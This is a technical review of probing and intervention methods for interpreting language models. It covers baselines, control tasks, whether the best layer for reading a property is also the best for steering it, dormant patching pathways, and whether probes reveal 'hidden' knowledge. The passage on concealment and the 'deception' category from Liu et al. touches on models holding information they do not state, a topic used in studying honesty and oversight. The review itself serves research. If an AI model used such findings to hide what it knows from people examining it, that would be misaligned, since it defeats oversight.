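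Checking whether two sites' intervals overlap can miss a real difference, because it ignores the fact that both probes face the same examples. Suppose two probes score 82% and 80% on 1,000 examples. Each has an interval of about 2.5 points on either side, so the intervals overlap. But if the probes differ on only 30 examples, and the first is right on 25 of those, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3 times in 10,000. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) uses a paired test of this kind to compare layers as predictors of brain activity. It takes the difference between two layers for each participant, flips the signs at random 10,000 times, and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the real one. A paired test might also distinguish layer 23 from the pair, but a difference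 of 0.002 would hardly matter.

Subhnil and colleagues chose the layer using only the correctness of final answers, so the choice couldn't have been tuned to favor the later findings about kinds of failure. The token position was a bigger problem than the layer. Because of a padding error, the stored vectors came from up to 512 tokens before the intended position. For the final step of a solution, only about half of the vectors came from that step. Subhnil and colleagues disclose the error but did not recompute the results.

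### What the controls rule out

A good score on fresh data shows that a probe can predict the label, but not that the model did anything to make the label predictable. The easiest check is to run the same probe at layer 0, the input embedding.

Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained probes on Gemma 3 1B to tell positive adjectives from negative ones in simple sentences. No adjective appeared in both the training and test sets. Accuracy was 100% at layer 0 and stayed there through nearly all of the model's 26 layers. Words like "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings, so the probe could classify a new adjective by its resemblance to familiar ones. On its own, a perfect score at layer 12 would have looked like evidence that the middle layers compute sentiment, even though the embeddings already separated positive adjectives from negative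 ones.

Leung then added negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. Neither the adjective nor the "not" determines the label alone, and a linear probe on averaged embeddings can't combine them. The probe's accuracy was 50% at layer 0, 73% at layer 4 and 100% at layer 8, so its success depended on computation in the early layers.

The token position affects what the layer-0 control can rule out. Vicidomini read the period at the end of each sentence, whose embedding is always the same, so the layer-0 score of exactly 0.5 can't show whether individual words reveal the answer. Leung's probes averaged the vectors of all the tokens, so their layer-0 control does test this.

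A text-only classifier rules out more elaborate shortcuts. Subhnil and colleagues trained one on eleven features of the written solution, such as sentence length and how often the model checks or abandons its work. It predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model, while their probe on the internal vectors scored 0.81 for both. They had decided in advance that the probe had to beat the classifier by at least 0.05, so it failed. A weaker classifier on the same features scored only 0.75 and 0.74, and the probe would have passed against it, so a text-only control needs a strong classifier.

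A probe score that rises from layer to layer does not remove the need for this control. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, used probes on small Llama 3 models to find phrases in Augustine's sermons that parallel each other in form and meaning. In the 1B model, the score rose from about 0.74 in the first layers to over 0.90 in later ones (1 is perfect), as it might if the model were gradually building up an abstract property. But parallel phrases tend to be close together, and a baseline that used only the distance between two phrases scored 0.98, better than any probe. Adding the model's vectors to the distance made almost no difference.

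*From Behavior to Mechanism* uses a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, as its text-only control. This model read the same prompts but didn't write the responses, and a probe on it reached an accuracy of 0.72. Simple properties of the prompts, such as their ambiguity, can't explain the larger model's lead of about 14 points, but part of that lead could come from reading the prompts in more detail.

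An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights, so its score shows how well a probe can do when the model has learned nothing. Jeon and colleagues found that for half of their models, the untrained version matched or beat the trained one on recognizing sleep stages and emotions. Someone who probed only the trained models would have credited training with what the architecture and input already provided.

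### Which layer of ELMo represents parts of speech?

Shuffling the labels shows how accurate a probe can be by chance. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used random labels to measure memorization instead. They gave each distinct word one random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Most words in the test set also appear in the training set, so a probe can do well by memorizing each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the real accuracy minus the control accuracy.

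The table gives results for linear probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers above its word embeddings. The control accuracies were calculated from the published selectivities.

| Site | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

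The first layer scores 0.6 points higher on accuracy, but the second scores 5.4 points higher on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses their identity to predict parts of speech. The second layer's accuracy is only 0.3 points higher than the untrained network's, which by itself would suggest that the layer had learned almost nothing.

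The reversal comes entirely from accuracy on the control task, which drops by 6.0 points between the layers, so it doesn't mean that the second layer represents parts of speech better. A site's selectivity can rise just because words are harder to identify there, even if parts of speech are no easier to predict.

Later papers criticized the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control, so pure memorization is the best strategy for the control but not for the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked the least selective when measured with the control and the most selective by another test. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that counts the bits needed to transmit the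 labels with the probe's help, including the bits needed to describe the probe, so memorization counts against the probe.

Another limit of shuffled labels is that they can't show that the answer was already available in the input, although they can reveal that a probe is memorizing. Leung's sentiment probe had a selectivity as high as 0.73 by this measure, even though the embedding alone gave perfect accuracy. The 0.73 is also suspicious because, if real accuracy was 100%, control accuracy was 27%, about three standard errors below guessing on 48 test sentences. Reporting the highest selectivity of 27 sites makes chance results like this more likely.

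The same basic idea is still used in controls that target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which vectors from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into a run without reasoning. Vectors from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

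Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, returned to the question about ELMo with a better method. They trained one probe on the word embedding $B$ together with a layer's vector $\phi$, and another on the embedding with zeros in place of the layer:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi])-\mathrm{Perf}([B;0])$$

Both probes receive the word as input, so the difference between their scores measures only what the layer adds. For broad parts of speech, the first layer added 0.22 bits and the second 0.20. The usual method, which subtracts the embedding's score from each layer's score, gave 0.20 and 0.16. The first layer still leads, as accuracy suggested, but by half as much. In RoBERTa, a transformer with 12 layers, conditional probing showed that the part-of-speech information already present in the embedding fades in later layers, while what the network adds from context lasts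 much deeper. Without conditional probing, part-of-speech information as a whole had seemed to fade.

Claims about the order in which a model's layers process language face a similar difficulty. Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) that BERT follows the traditional sequence, from parts of speech and parsing to names, the roles of participants in an event, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. Niu and colleagues re-examined such findings in 2022, and McGovern and colleagues summarize the result as showing that apparent layer effects may be artifacts of token position and training dynamics. A layer sweep is therefore worth repeating at several token positions and with several random seeds before anyone infers an order from it.

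## Testing whether the model uses what is read at a site

A fair comparison of sites can show where a probe predicts a property best, but not whether the model uses the property there. Suppose the residual stream holds a statement's truth in one coordinate and its length in another, and later layers read only the length. A probe can find both, but changing the truth coordinate would not affect the output.

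To learn whether the model uses a property, researchers change the vector and observe the output. They often do this at the layer where their probe scored highest. This shortcut assumes that the best layer for reading a property is also the best for intervening on it.

### Changes that come too late or get undone

A change at a late layer leaves little computation to act on it. The extreme case is the residual stream after the last layer, $r$, which no attention or MLP block reads. Suppose steering adds a direction $v$ of length 1, scaled to a small fraction $\alpha$ of the length of $r$. The divisor in RMSNorm hardly changes, so the logits are approximately

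$$y\approx W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(r)+\alpha\sqrt{d}\;W_U(\gamma\odot v)$$

The added term is the same at every token, so steering here raises or lowers each vocabulary word's score by a fixed amount. It can make a text more joyful only if $v$ favors joyful words. The same change at a middle layer passes through many more blocks, which can make it favor different words in different contexts.

A change made at an early layer can affect many later layers, but those layers may undo it. Suppose seven layers each halve any shift along some direction. A shift of 2 added only before the first layer shrinks to 0.016 after the seventh, while adding 2 before every layer leaves a shift of 1.98.

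In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and asked it after each sentence how happy, sad or angry the story was. Linear probes at layer 9 predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering along a probe's direction was ineffective at a single layer but worked at seven layers at once. Bigelow and colleagues attribute the single-layer failure to correction by later layers. That may be part of the explanation, but steering along the difference between class means worked at a single layer, so the choice of direction must matter too.

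### Steering toward joy

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested the shortcut in three models that accept text, sound and images. They trained probes to distinguish anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes trained on sound or images and tested on text did best at the last of the 28 layers (layer 27, counting from 0).

The steering vector for joy was the difference between the average vectors for joyful and neutral inputs, with the two directions along which the data varied most removed. It was added to the residual stream at 12% of the length of the residual stream vector. A separate classifier estimated the probability that the generated text was joyful. The table shows the change in that probability over 30 prompts.

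| Steered layers | Change in joy score | 95% interval | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.02 | −0.08 to 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 18 | 0.15 | −0.004 to 0.31 | −0.07 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | 0.55 | 0.39 to 0.69 | −0.10 |

The 26-fold gap that Wang and colleagues report compares steering at four layers, including layer 18, with steering at layer 27 alone. Steering at layer 18 alone has about 7 times the effect of steering at layer 27, and adding the other three layers multiplies the effect by another 3.6. They argue that the position of the layers matters more than their number. The ratios support this, but the absolute gains do not, since moving from layer 27 to layer 18 adds 0.13 and steering at three more layers adds 0.40. The ratios are also unstable, because the effect at layer 27 is indistinguishable from zero. Steering at four late layers, such as 24 to 27, would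 have been a fairer comparison.

A larger experiment steered at each of the 28 layers separately, with 100 texts per setting. The effect on joy peaked at 0.19 at layer 18 and was close to zero in the last three layers. This is good evidence that the last layer is a poor place to steer, as the formula for the logits suggests.

The distance between the two peaks is less impressive. Averaged over joy, anger and sadness, steering worked best at layer 20, seven layers before the probe's accuracy peaked. But the probe had already reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, so choosing the earliest layer with near-maximum accuracy would have given the best layer for steering. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat reading and steering as separate if their peaks were at least five layers apart or if the correlation between the two curves was below 0.30. All three models met the peak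 criterion, but none met the correlation criterion.

The best probe layers in the three models were at 1.00, 0.81 and 0.29 of the network's depth, and the best steering layers were at 0.74, 0.48 and 0.54. The paper calls the steering band an architectural invariant, but three layers picked at random would fall within a band that narrow about one time in six. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, steering toward joy at four layers at once changed the score by only 0.02, so the location of its steering peak may not mean much.

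Wang and colleagues propose that steering at layer $L$ works to the extent that the property is readable there and enough layers remain:

$$\mathrm{steer}(L)\propto\max(0,\,p(L)-\theta)\times\max(0,\,L_{\max}-L-\tau)$$

Here $p(L)$ is the probe's accuracy, $L_{\max}$ is the last layer, and $\theta$ and $\tau$ are thresholds fitted to each model. The formula gives the correct steering peak for Qwen and is off by one layer for Phi-4-Multimodal, but this is an easy test because two thresholds are fitted to match one peak. The formula fails for MiniCPM, whose probe peaked at layer 10 and steering at layer 19. Both factors in the formula can only stay level or shrink after the probe's peak, so no choice of thresholds can put the steering peak later than the probe's.

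### Smaller gaps and late peaks

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) found a gap in only one of two diffusion language models, MDLM and SEDD, which share a 12-layer architecture but were trained with different objectives. They steered sentiment in both directions at three adjacent layers and measured how much the share of positive texts changed between the two extremes.

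In MDLM, the share moved by 74 percentage points at layers 5 to 7 and by 62 at layers 8 to 10, although the probe did best at layer 8. In SEDD, it moved by 39 points at layers 5 to 7 but by 91 at layers 8 to 10, and the probe also did better in the later layers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training objective determines whether there is a gap.

Two small models are weak evidence for such a general claim. The SEDD results cover only two groups of layers, and neither includes layer 11, where its probe peaked. Even in MDLM, choosing layers by probe accuracy would have weakened the effect only slightly, because layers 8 to 10 had 84% of the effect of layers 5 to 7. The probe's accuracy varied by only two points across layers 5 to 11, so it gave little reason to prefer any of these layers.

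In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) probed and steered three chat models at ten depths each. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the log-probability of a question's true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they measured the log-odds of positive over negative words directly after "Overall, the experience was". The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The two steering effects have different units, so their values can be compared only within a column.

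| Layer | Truthfulness, probe AUROC | Truthfulness, steering effect | Sentiment, probe AUROC | Sentiment, steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

For truthfulness, the best layers for reading and steering were only two to four layers apart in all three models. This would not count as a gap by the five-layer criterion of Wang and colleagues. But away from the peak, a probe can score high where steering has little effect. At layer 28, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.937, while steering had about 2% of the effect it had at layer 10.

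For sentiment, by contrast, steering in Llama and Qwen worked best at layer 28, the deepest layer tested. The way the researchers measured the effect may explain this. Steering at a late layer can directly raise the logits of "great" and "excellent", but raising the logits of a fixed set of words won't make true answers more likely across hundreds of different questions. The best layer for steering therefore depends on which behavior the researcher measures. Side effects could also explain part of the variation, because Sadeghi and Becker did not ensure that steering disturbed unrelated text equally at each layer.

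### The direction matters too

A probe's direction can work poorly for steering even at the right layer. Suppose one coordinate contains a property plus noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its direction is (1, −1), while the class means differ only along (1, 0). If later layers use only the first coordinate, a push of length 1 along the mean difference changes that coordinate by 1, and a push of the same length along the probe's direction changes it by 0.71. If later layers subtract the second coordinate from the first, as the probe does, these pushes change the result of the subtraction by 1 and 1.41, respectively.

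To see which kind of direction real models respond to, Sadeghi and Becker compared a series of directions

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class means and $\Sigma_W$ describes the variation within each class. A large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference, and a smaller one corrects for noise. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property, steering favored directions closer to the mean difference than probing did.

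How well a probe's direction steers a model, compared with the mean difference, depends on the property. At the main layer studied, the best probe direction for truthfulness had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the mean difference, while the best one for sentiment steered about as well as the mean difference. A failed attempt to steer with a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property at that layer.

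### Where models store facts

Meng and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, a kind of patching, to find where a model recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. The results pointed to MLP blocks in the middle layers, and the researchers changed the weights of one such block to insert new facts.

Hase and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing did not predict which layer was best to edit. Jiang (2026) cites this in *Refit the Probe* as a precedent for finding that the most readable layer isn't the one where an intervention has the largest effect.

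Causal tracing and editing can disagree because they test different things. Causal tracing finds vectors sufficient to restore an answer in a run damaged by noise. An edit adds something new, and it can succeed at any site whose output can affect the answer, including one that normally contributes nothing to it.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) repeats an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues steered a model toward truthful answers at the attention heads where probes did best. In Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, the usual steering vectors worked much better at the 16 heads with the best probes than at 16 random heads. This looks like good evidence that those heads represent truthfulness.

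The researchers then used training to find the best possible edit at each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the attention output projections throughout the model. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were just as effective, and none of the five had a high probe score.

This result undermines the inference that truthfulness is represented wherever an edit succeeds. The chosen heads kept only a slight advantage, on a multiple-choice measure. But the result doesn't show that truthfulness is represented everywhere, because a trained edit can supply information that the head never had. Such an edit tests what a head can be made to do rather than what it does in an ordinary run.

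### A patch through a dormant pathway

Patching can also produce the expected change in output through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) described this problem for patches that replace only part of a vector, such as its component along one direction. Suppose a property $x$ is either 1 or −1, the vector is $h=(x,0,x)$, and the output is $2h_2+h_3$. The output does not depend on $h_1$. It does depend on $h_2$, but $h_2$ is always 0, so $x$ normally affects the output only through $h_3$.

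Patching along $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with vector $h'$ gives

$$\tilde{h}=h+\big(v\cdot(h'-h)\big)\,v$$

If $x$ is −1 in the original run and 1 in the other, the patched vector is (0, 1, −1) and the output is 2 − 1 = 1, the same as in the other run. The patch produces this output by using the difference in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$, a pathway that is dormant on every real input, while $h_3$ keeps its old value. The matching output therefore doesn't show that the patch has found where the model represents $x$.

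Makelov and colleagues argued that researchers who search for the most effective direction can find such pathways by accident. They also linked the effect to fact editing, which would help explain why edits succeed at layers that causal tracing doesn't identify.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations most researchers would accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. The dispute is partly about what counts as a faithful explanation when a model spreads a property over many neurons, but both sides agree that an effect on the output doesn't by itself show whether an explanation is faithful.

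One easy check is to patch $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately. In the example, neither patch has any effect, which would be odd if either were part of the normal route. Replacing the entire vector avoids this problem because the result is one the model produces on a real input, but it also changes everything else represented at that site.

### Removing a direction but not the information

Ablation has the opposite weakness, because it can fail to remove the property it targets. Suppose a vector contains the same property twice, as $(y,y)$, and a probe reads the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero makes the probe fail, but a new probe can read $y$ from the second. If the model reads the first coordinate, its performance collapses even though the vector still contains $y$. If it reads the second, its performance doesn't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't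 need $y$.

Jiang tested for this in small transformers and recurrent networks trained on three tasks: tracking whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, combining permutations of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. After removing the probe's direction at one layer, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered vectors. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

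To remove more of the information, Jiang repeatedly trained a probe and removed its direction, until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. On the first two tasks, the models had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was removed, which suggested that they hardly used the property. When the larger subspace was removed, they lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and model. They lost at most 4% when random subspaces of the same size were removed, so the damage didn't come just from deleting many dimensions.

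One run in the tenth combination is a rare example of a readable property that the model didn't need in that form. Removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51%, about chance, but the model performed the task as well as before. It may have used a nonlinear representation at that layer, which this method cannot remove.

The results for brackets are harder to interpret because removing 100 random dimensions was also very damaging. With only 32 dimensions removed, the transformer lost 83% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 4% for a random subspace. In pretrained models with wider vectors, the procedure usually reached its limit before the property became unreadable, so their losses probably underestimate how much they depend on the property.

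Jiang also found that in Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer fine-tuned to count brackets, the probe did best at layer 11, but removing the probe's direction did the most harm at layer 7. Removing one direction leaves the information in place, so this result shows where the model is most sensitive to that direction, not where it most needs the property.

### Steering fails but patching works

Steering and patching can lead to different conclusions about the same property. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, studied sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one who would leave. If "told" replaces "promised", Mary would leave instead. Choosing the name nearest to "leave" therefore works for "told" but fails for "promised". Their test has 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of each type.

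The chat version of Qwen3-0.6B answered 25% of questions about the "promised" type correctly, below the 50% that guessing between the two names would give. The best linear probe identified the right person 90% of the time. Lu and colleagues tried to correct the wrong answers by steering at layer 16, where the probe did best overall. They used both the probe's direction and the difference between class means, at strengths from −5 to 5, with positive values pushing toward the right answer.

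None of the 18 wrong answers changed at any strength. Patching, which replaced the vectors at the two names and the verb with those from another sentence of the same type and language, did have an effect. At layer 26, the share of wrong answers it corrected was 0.37 higher when the model had answered the other sentence correctly than when it had answered it wrongly. At layer 20, the share was 0.05 lower.

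Patching worked best within about two layers of the probe's peak in two base models, but ten layers later in two chat models. Lu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into a chat model, moves the usable form of the information to later layers.

The evidence for this shift is preliminary. The patching tests started at the probe's best layer, so they could not have found an earlier peak. The larger chat model, Qwen3-14B, had answered only five of the 24 relevant questions wrongly, which left few answers to correct. The smaller model's peak at layer 26 is also surprising, because at most two of its 28 layers remain to carry the change from the names and verb to the answer.

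Steering may have failed for a simpler reason. When the researchers tested probes on verbs left out of the training data, accuracy for "promised"-type sentences fell by at least 30 points in every model except Qwen3-14B. In the 0.6B model, the probe had probably learned which verbs go with which answer, so pushing along its direction needn't change which person the model represents as leaving. The reported steering results also came from layer 16, while the patching results came from layer 26. Steering at layer 26, with a direction computed there, would help show whether the results differed because of the method or the layer.

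## Wording a claim about what a model knows

Papers often go from a probe score to a statement about knowledge in a single sentence. The argument in between has several steps, and each needs evidence that the one before it doesn't supply. If P is some property, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises, the steps are:

1. A probe predicts P from the vectors at some site.
2. Those vectors carry information about P.
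3. The model represents P.
4. The model uses P.
5. The model knows P.

### What each step requires

Moving from step 1 to step 2 requires a probe that beats sensible baselines on held-out examples. We learn little about the model from step 2 because, as *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues, the input sentence already contains the same information. A probe can also show that the information is easy to read out, but only for that kind of probe, so a claim at this level should specify which kind was used.

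Whether step 3 follows depends on one's theory of representation. Some theories equate representing something with carrying information about it, as smoke does about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that a good probe is nearly enough to establish step 3 on those theories. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding also requires that the model use the information about P in its task and that it be possible for a vector to misrepresent P.

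In one of Harding's invented examples, the text encoder BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher could change the vector until probes classified the word as a noun, then see whether BERT's judgment changes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure.

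On Harding's account, step 4 comes before step 3 because use is one of the conditions. Evidence for use must come from an intervention. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a story in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while Maxi is away. If changing the model's encoding of Maxi's belief from blue to green makes the model answer that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, the encoding probably helps to produce the answer.

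The main objection is that an edit can change the output through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs. Ablation is also difficult, because nobody knows how the later layers decode P. Harding therefore requires an ablation to reduce the confidence of every plausible probe, not only the one the researcher trained, and to leave other properties unchanged.

Showing that a model uses a property in one task does not establish knowledge as most people understand it, because that property might match truth on the test sentences but differ from it elsewhere. How much more evidence step 5 needs depends on the definition of "know".

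### What a failed probe shows

Successful and failed probes are not equally informative. Write $H(Z)$ for the uncertainty about a property $Z$ before anyone looks at the vector $h$, and $L$ for a probe's expected loss on new examples, both in bits. The loss can't be smaller than the uncertainty that remains once $h$ is known, so, as Harding explains,

$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)\ \ge\ H(Z)-L$$

For a balanced yes-or-no property, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. If a probe has a loss of 0.3 bits, the vector holds at least 0.7 bits of information about the property. If the probe fails, with a loss of 1 bit, the lower bound is 0 bits, which is true of any vector, so the real amount could be anywhere between 0 and 1 bit.

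The same reasoning applies to accuracy. In the case that opened this report, Villuri and colleagues' probe classified 89.8% of conclusions correctly, which guarantees at least 0.52 bits of information out of a possible 1, apart from sampling error. Finding a better probe later cannot lower that figure.

A null result is more convincing when the same method succeeds on an easier version of the task. Villuri and colleagues made this comparison by asking Qwen3-0.6B whether an ant ended at a given position after a series of moves on a grid, such as three units left and two units up. The wrong positions were the correct endpoints of other paths, so the position alone did not reveal the answer. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.704 with two or three moves and 0.581 with four to six. They concluded that in the harder case the model had essentially no verdict to find.

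The method works on the easier paths, so it can detect a verdict in this model. But the score of 0.581 on the longer paths would still be more than five standard errors above chance, because with 1,600 balanced and independent trials, the AUROC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.014. The model may track a few of the longer paths, or track all of them very roughly. It may also hold the position at another token or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

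### Was the verdict hidden?

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions, while the probe was right 89.8% of the time. The model's YES and NO logits already contain most of the signal, so it would be misleading to say that the model has hidden knowledge of validity. Moving the threshold on the difference between those logits raises accuracy from 50% to 81%, so fitting one number closes 31 points of the 39.8-point gap between the model's answers and the probe's.

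Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a model's answers reveal nothing about P:

| Situation | Probe | Output logits | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Ranks P well | Rank P well, but all fall on one side of the threshold | A new threshold |
| Concealment | Ranks P well | Don't rank P | Access to internal vectors |
| Absence | Fails | Don't rank P | Nothing tested |

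The small model's errors are mostly due to miscalibration. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as setting a new threshold. With the examples, the average logit difference moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 82%, while the AUROC of the logits hardly changed (0.880 to 0.893). Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, accuracy was lower the further the average logit difference was from zero (rank correlation −0.93).

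Changing the threshold does not fix every error. When the prompt used arbitrary letters in place of words like YES and NO, the logits of the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement, which means they separated the two answers well but with the letters reversed.

"Hidden" therefore needs an observer. The verdict is hidden from someone who sees only the word YES, and mostly visible to someone who sees two logits. Someone who sees all the logits may see as much as a linear probe on the last layer does. If $n$ is the normalized final vector and the unembedding $W_U$ has full column rank, which is normal when the vocabulary is much larger than the width, then

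$$y=W_U\,n\quad\Rightarrow\quad w\cdot n=w\cdot(W_U^{+}y)$$

where $W_U^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. Any linear probe on $n$ is thus also a linear probe on the output. Only what an earlier layer holds and the last one lacks is hidden from this observer.

The gap between the probe and the two logits was 0.08 at 0.6 billion parameters but only about 0.01 at 4 and 8 billion. The remaining gap isn't simply information that the probe can read but that doesn't show up in the model's answers, because each was right on some trials that the other got wrong. The 4B model got 82 trials wrong, and a probe got 52 of those (63%) right. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, or 60 errors, so it must have been wrong on about 30 trials that the model answered correctly.

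Claims of hidden knowledge are harder to establish when a model writes free text. Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusions themselves. For the 4B model, ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, scored 0.13 higher than the probes at predicting correctness. McGovern and colleagues' study of parallel phrases has a similar weakness. Small Llama models scored 0.93 when probed and 0.17 to 0.18 when prompted. But the distance between phrases predicts the answer better than the probes do, and the prompts shuffled the candidate phrases to remove that cue.

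### The calibration explanation

The idea that probes mainly correct a model's confidence is older. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared linear probes with the answers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J on three sets of factual questions and sorted the disagreements into types. In "confabulation", the model is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. In "deception", both are confident and only the probe is right. They took this term from earlier papers and made no claim about intentions. In "heterogeneity", the model and the probe each do better on different questions.

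Most disagreements between the probes and the models were confabulation or heterogeneity. The probes' confidence matched their accuracy much better than the models' confidence did, and Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' success to this. Averaging the probe's and the model's predictions was often more accurate than using either alone. On science questions, GPT-J scored 84.1%, its probe 88.6% and the combination 90.5%.

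"Deception" was common in only one dataset, CREAK, where GPT-J scored 50.4% and its probe 71.0%. A model that called every statement true would also score about 50%, so CREAK may be an early case of the threshold problem. Liu and colleagues suspected a better prompt would change that result. The comparison was also uneven, because only the probes were trained on labeled examples. When GPT2-XL was also trained on labeled examples, its answers scored 6.9 and 4.0 points higher than the probe on two of the datasets and 1.7 points lower on the third.

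### Definitions of knowledge and belief

Later work provides evidence that calibration can't explain away so easily. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge relative to a method $S$ of scoring answers. For a question $q$ with correct answers $A$ and plausible wrong answers $B$, the degree of knowledge is the share of pairs in the right order:

$$K_q(S)=\frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a)>S(q,b)\big]$$

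One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. There were two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would write them put three pairs in the right order, for a $K$ (the fraction of pairs ordered correctly) of 0.375. Asking the model whether each answer was true, and ranking by the probability of "True", put five in the right order. A linear probe on the model's hidden states ordered all eight correctly.

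Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score yields a higher average $K$ than every score based on token probabilities. Over about 1,700 questions, the probe beat the best of three such scores by 40% on average, ranging from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

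Adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves $K$ unchanged, so a shifted threshold can't produce this gap. The "every" requirement in the definition is harder to satisfy, because a classifier trained on all the token probabilities would also count as external, and it could do nearly everything that a linear probe on the normalized final state can do. The experiment shows that a trained probe beats three untrained scores.

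The probe may also have done well partly by recognizing typical-looking answers, since its correct training examples were the model's top answers and its wrong ones were sampled at high temperature, which produces odder text. Scoring the answers without the questions would show how much the probe relies on this. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

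Philosophers have set stricter conditions for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four, each a matter of degree:

- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right where we expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: it respects logic and gives the same verdict on rephrased sentences.
- Uniformity: one way of decoding it works across subjects.
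- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

Accuracy alone is too weak to show that a probe detects truth, because other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any practical dataset. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a truth probe trained on sentences without negations. Its accuracy was over 80% on ordinary sentences and 40% to 60% once they added negated ones.

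Others define belief by behavior. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, looks for answers that stay consistent across related questions. Villuri and colleagues call P known to the degree that a linear probe can predict it. Applied to Qwen3-0.6B and validity, the definitions disagree:

| Definition | Does the model know or believe? |
|---|---|
| Villuri and colleagues | Yes, with an AUROC of 0.964 |
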